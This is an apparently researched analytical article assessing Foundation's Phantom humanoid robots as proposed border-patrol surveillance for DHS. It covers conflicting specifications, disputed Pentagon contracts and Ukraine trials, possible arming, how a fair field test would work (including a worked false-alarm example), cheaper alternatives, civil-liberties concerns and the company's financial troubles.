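| | Phantom MK-1 | Phantom MK2 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 feet 9 inches or 5 feet 11 inches | 6 feet |
| Weight | About 176 pounds | About 195 pounds |
| Payload | 44 or 88 pounds | 200 pounds |
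| Protection from rain and dust | Poor | Improved |

Foundation's website lists two payloads for the MK-1, 40 and 20 kilograms, and NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* uses the lower figure. Reports of the robot's speed also conflict. Electronics For You's *Humanoid robots proposed to patrol rugged southern border* gives a top speed of 6.7 meters per second, a fast run, while 刘 (2026), in *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人*, gives 6.1 kilometers per hour, a brisk walk. The slower speed equals 1.7 meters per second, so the 6.7 figure may be a misprint.

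Battery life matters more than speed for a patrol, but Foundation's December announcement about the MK2 did not give the robot's battery life. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), a Ukrainian report, lists short battery life among the MK-1's weaknesses, along with poor protection from moisture and dust. According to the report, the new model only partly solves these problems.

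It is also unclear how much Phantom can do without a person controlling it. Pathak said it crosses rough ground autonomously, but the Fox article describes autonomous reconnaissance as the company's goal. For CNET's *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, Orrall controlled an MK-1 with a virtual reality headset. Focal News, a small San Francisco news site, reported in *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) that in July 2026 the robot failed to finish loading mortar shells in 15 minutes. Loading shells is a different skill from walking a trail, so the failure is weak evidence about patrols, but it is a reason to ask for test results rather than a list of abilities.

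Pathak has put the price for government buyers at $300,000 per robot, as 刘 reports, and the rent for industrial customers at about $100,000 a year. Foundation hopes to bring the cost below $20,000 in the long term, according to Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*.

### Disputed contracts and field trials

Foundation's military record is too uncertain to be useful evidence. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* reported that the company had secured a $24 million contract to test Phantom. Focal News found no such contract with Foundation in federal spending records, only four contracts worth a total of $3.22 million held by a Foundation subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. The $24 million figure may come from an earlier award to Boardwalk's research partner, IHMC.

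Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the company's Pentagon contracts "corruption in plain sight", according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. If DHS ever bought Foundation's Phantom robot, published test results would help show whether it had chosen the robot on merit.

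The Ukraine trials are even more doubtful. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reports that Foundation sent two MK-1s to Ukraine in early 2026 and called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theater. But Craig Smith, a journalist who traveled with the team, said they never entered Ukraine, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology organization, confirmed that no demonstrations took place, according to Focal News. LeBlanc later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo."

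News reports in late November still credited the trials with improving the MK2. A named witness and a Ukrainian organization both contradict the company, so the trip should not count as evidence that Phantom works in the field.

### Watching, alerting and possibly carrying weapons

Pathak wants Phantom to watch places that people, vehicles, drones and fixed cameras have trouble reaching, and perhaps to search tunnels. The robot would detect people and alert human officers, who would decide what to do. Pathak argued that robots could watch around the clock while officers stayed safe. Pathak also asked why there were still humans at the border if drones and watchtowers could "solve for everything".

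Border agents question people, make arrests and help the injured, none of which a robot that only sends alerts does. To be worth using, Phantom would have to find people whom existing sensors miss, or do the sensors' job for less money.

Pathak also told Fox that Foundation would arm robots for border operations if the federal government asked, but said he did not expect the robots to make enforcement decisions on their own in the near future. This fits the company's other plans. LeBlanc told Time that the long-term goal was a robot that could use "any weapon that a human can use", and Foundation has said it will follow Pentagon rules that require human authorization. NewsNation notes that major rivals have pledged not to weaponize their robots.

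### What a demonstration would have to show

Pathak said a pilot could start "tomorrow", but also named weather resistance as one of the MK-1's main limitations. DHS would need results from unrehearsed routes over loose rock, brush and dry riverbeds, in summer heat and at night, because a short demonstration on a dry day would not show whether the robot could patrol.

The basic measure is how far the robot walks before someone has to help it. Testers should count remote steering as help, because an agent who is steering a robot is not free for other work. They should also record every fall and whether the robot got up alone. If a 176-pound robot falls in a canyon and stays down, agents have to go in to retrieve it, and the robot was supposed to spare them such trips.

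The number of robots a post needs depends on how long each one can run between charges. As a hypothetical example, if a Phantom could patrol for three hours and then needed three hours to recharge, continuous coverage would take at least two robots, or $600,000 at Pathak's price, before repairs and spares. Robots would need a separate test in tunnels because rock and soil block radio signals, which could stop a robot from sending an alert after it detects someone.

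To measure how well a robot detects people, testers have to know how many were there. They could send volunteers through the area at recorded times, then count how many the robot missed and how often it reported an animal or a moving bush as a person. They should report day and night results separately, because good daytime results could hide poor performance after dark in a combined average.

### Why a 2% false-alarm rate can be too high

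Suppose a robot sees 1,000 moving objects in a night, of which 10 are people and 990 are animals, plants or other things. Suppose it also detects 95% of the people and mistakes 2% of the other objects for people. On average, it would send 9.5 true alerts and 19.8 false ones. Only about one alert in three would be correct, even though both rates sound good.

The table shows how the result changes. All the figures are invented, and none describes Phantom.

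| People among 1,000 objects | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 70% | 5% | 7.0 | 49.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 2% | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |

The last row matters most in remote places, where few people pass. With the same robot and error rates, 19 of every 20 alerts would be false. Handling 20 false alarms a night would take agents about three minutes if they could dismiss each one by looking at a picture for ten seconds, but 20 hours if each one required an hour's drive.

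Even a correct alert may not indicate a border crossing. Ranchers, hikers and agents walk in the same areas, and a robot that only recognizes people cannot distinguish them from people who crossed illegally.

### Cheaper ways to watch the same ground

Customs and Border Protection, the DHS agency that includes the Border Patrol, already has goals it could use to judge Phantom. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) lists lower costs, fewer missed detections and less dependence on human operators, so that more agents can work in the field. A fair trial would put Phantom, a tower, a drone and a robot dog on the same stretch of border and compare their cost per person correctly detected, including the wages of operators and repair crews.

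Phantom would cost more than some alternatives. According to the digital rights group EFF, Honolulu's police paid $150,000 for a robot dog, which is half of what Pathak wants for a humanoid. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts Ukrainian ground robots at $10,000 to $30,000 each, though they too have limited battery life. DHS also has experience with robot dogs. EFF described border tests of models made by Ghost Robotics, and Morris (2024), in *Department of Homeland Security to use robot dogs in raids*, reported that the department had developed one called NEO for raids.

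The human shape is most useful for jobs that need hands, such as opening gates, climbing ladders or carrying equipment. Surveillance mainly needs a good sensor in the right place. Unless Phantom can reach places that a robot dog can't, DHS would be paying for arms and hands that the robot would hardly use in the proposed job.

### Civil liberties

Objections to border robots predate Phantom. When DHS was testing robot dogs in 2022, Common Dreams (2022) argued that border residents were already among the most heavily surveilled people in the country and that the technology would spread inland. It noted that Customs and Border Protection had flown drones over a protest in Minneapolis. EFF worried about weapons because Ghost Robotics had recently displayed an armed robot dog.

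The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* calls for rules on how agents use such machines as well as on which ones the agency buys. It argues that an agency can arm a robot after purchase, and that even an unarmed robot can injure someone with its limbs.

Pathak replies that humans would make the decisions and officers would be safer. Supporters could add that the robots might find migrants who are lost or dying in the desert. Human control is a reasonable answer to the fear that a robot will use force on its own, if officers have time to check what it reports. But human control doesn't address surveillance, because the robot would film a rancher's family whether or not an officer later acted on the images. Limits on where the robots go, how long DHS keeps the recordings and who may see them would address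 that more directly. Because Foundation is willing to supply armed robots, it would also be unwise to assume that the border robots will stay unarmed without a written rule.

### The connection to the ban

There is no evidence that the ban led to the border proposal or the reverse, although they came at about the same time. The Fox article does not mention the ban. The FCC's listing does not govern federal purchases, so it did not limit DHS's choice between Phantom and foreign robots.

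The ban matters more for Foundation's plan to lease robots to private companies. The company describes the MK2 as "designed and built in America", but that does not prove that it passes the domestic-content test. In 2025 Foundation ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, for a plan to build 100 robots, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). It is unclear whether the MK2 uses any of these parts.

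### Foundation's troubles since August

As of early December 2026, no DHS pilot or contract with Foundation is known to have followed. Wilkins reported, citing CNBC, that the company missed payroll on 30 October after Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from it. IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026) reported that employees had also lost their health benefits.

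Foundation Future Industries dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November, and he sued the company and Pathak a week later. LeBlanc claims that Pathak fired him for raising concerns about the loan and the missed pay, and that Foundation owes vendors and creditors about $7 million. Baro Studio had already sued in August for $1.25 million. Foundation said in a statement dated 7 December that it had dismissed LeBlanc for cause after an internal investigation, and that its board supported Pathak.

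These disputes bear on whether DHS could depend on Phantom, though they don't show whether it can walk a trail. A fleet of patrol robots would need spare parts, repairs and security updates for years. Foundation plans to begin early production of the MK2 in early 2027, and said in its December statement that it was still looking for a permanent chief financial officer. In the same statement, it listed mines, ports, construction sites and production lines as workplaces for the new robot, but did not mention the border.
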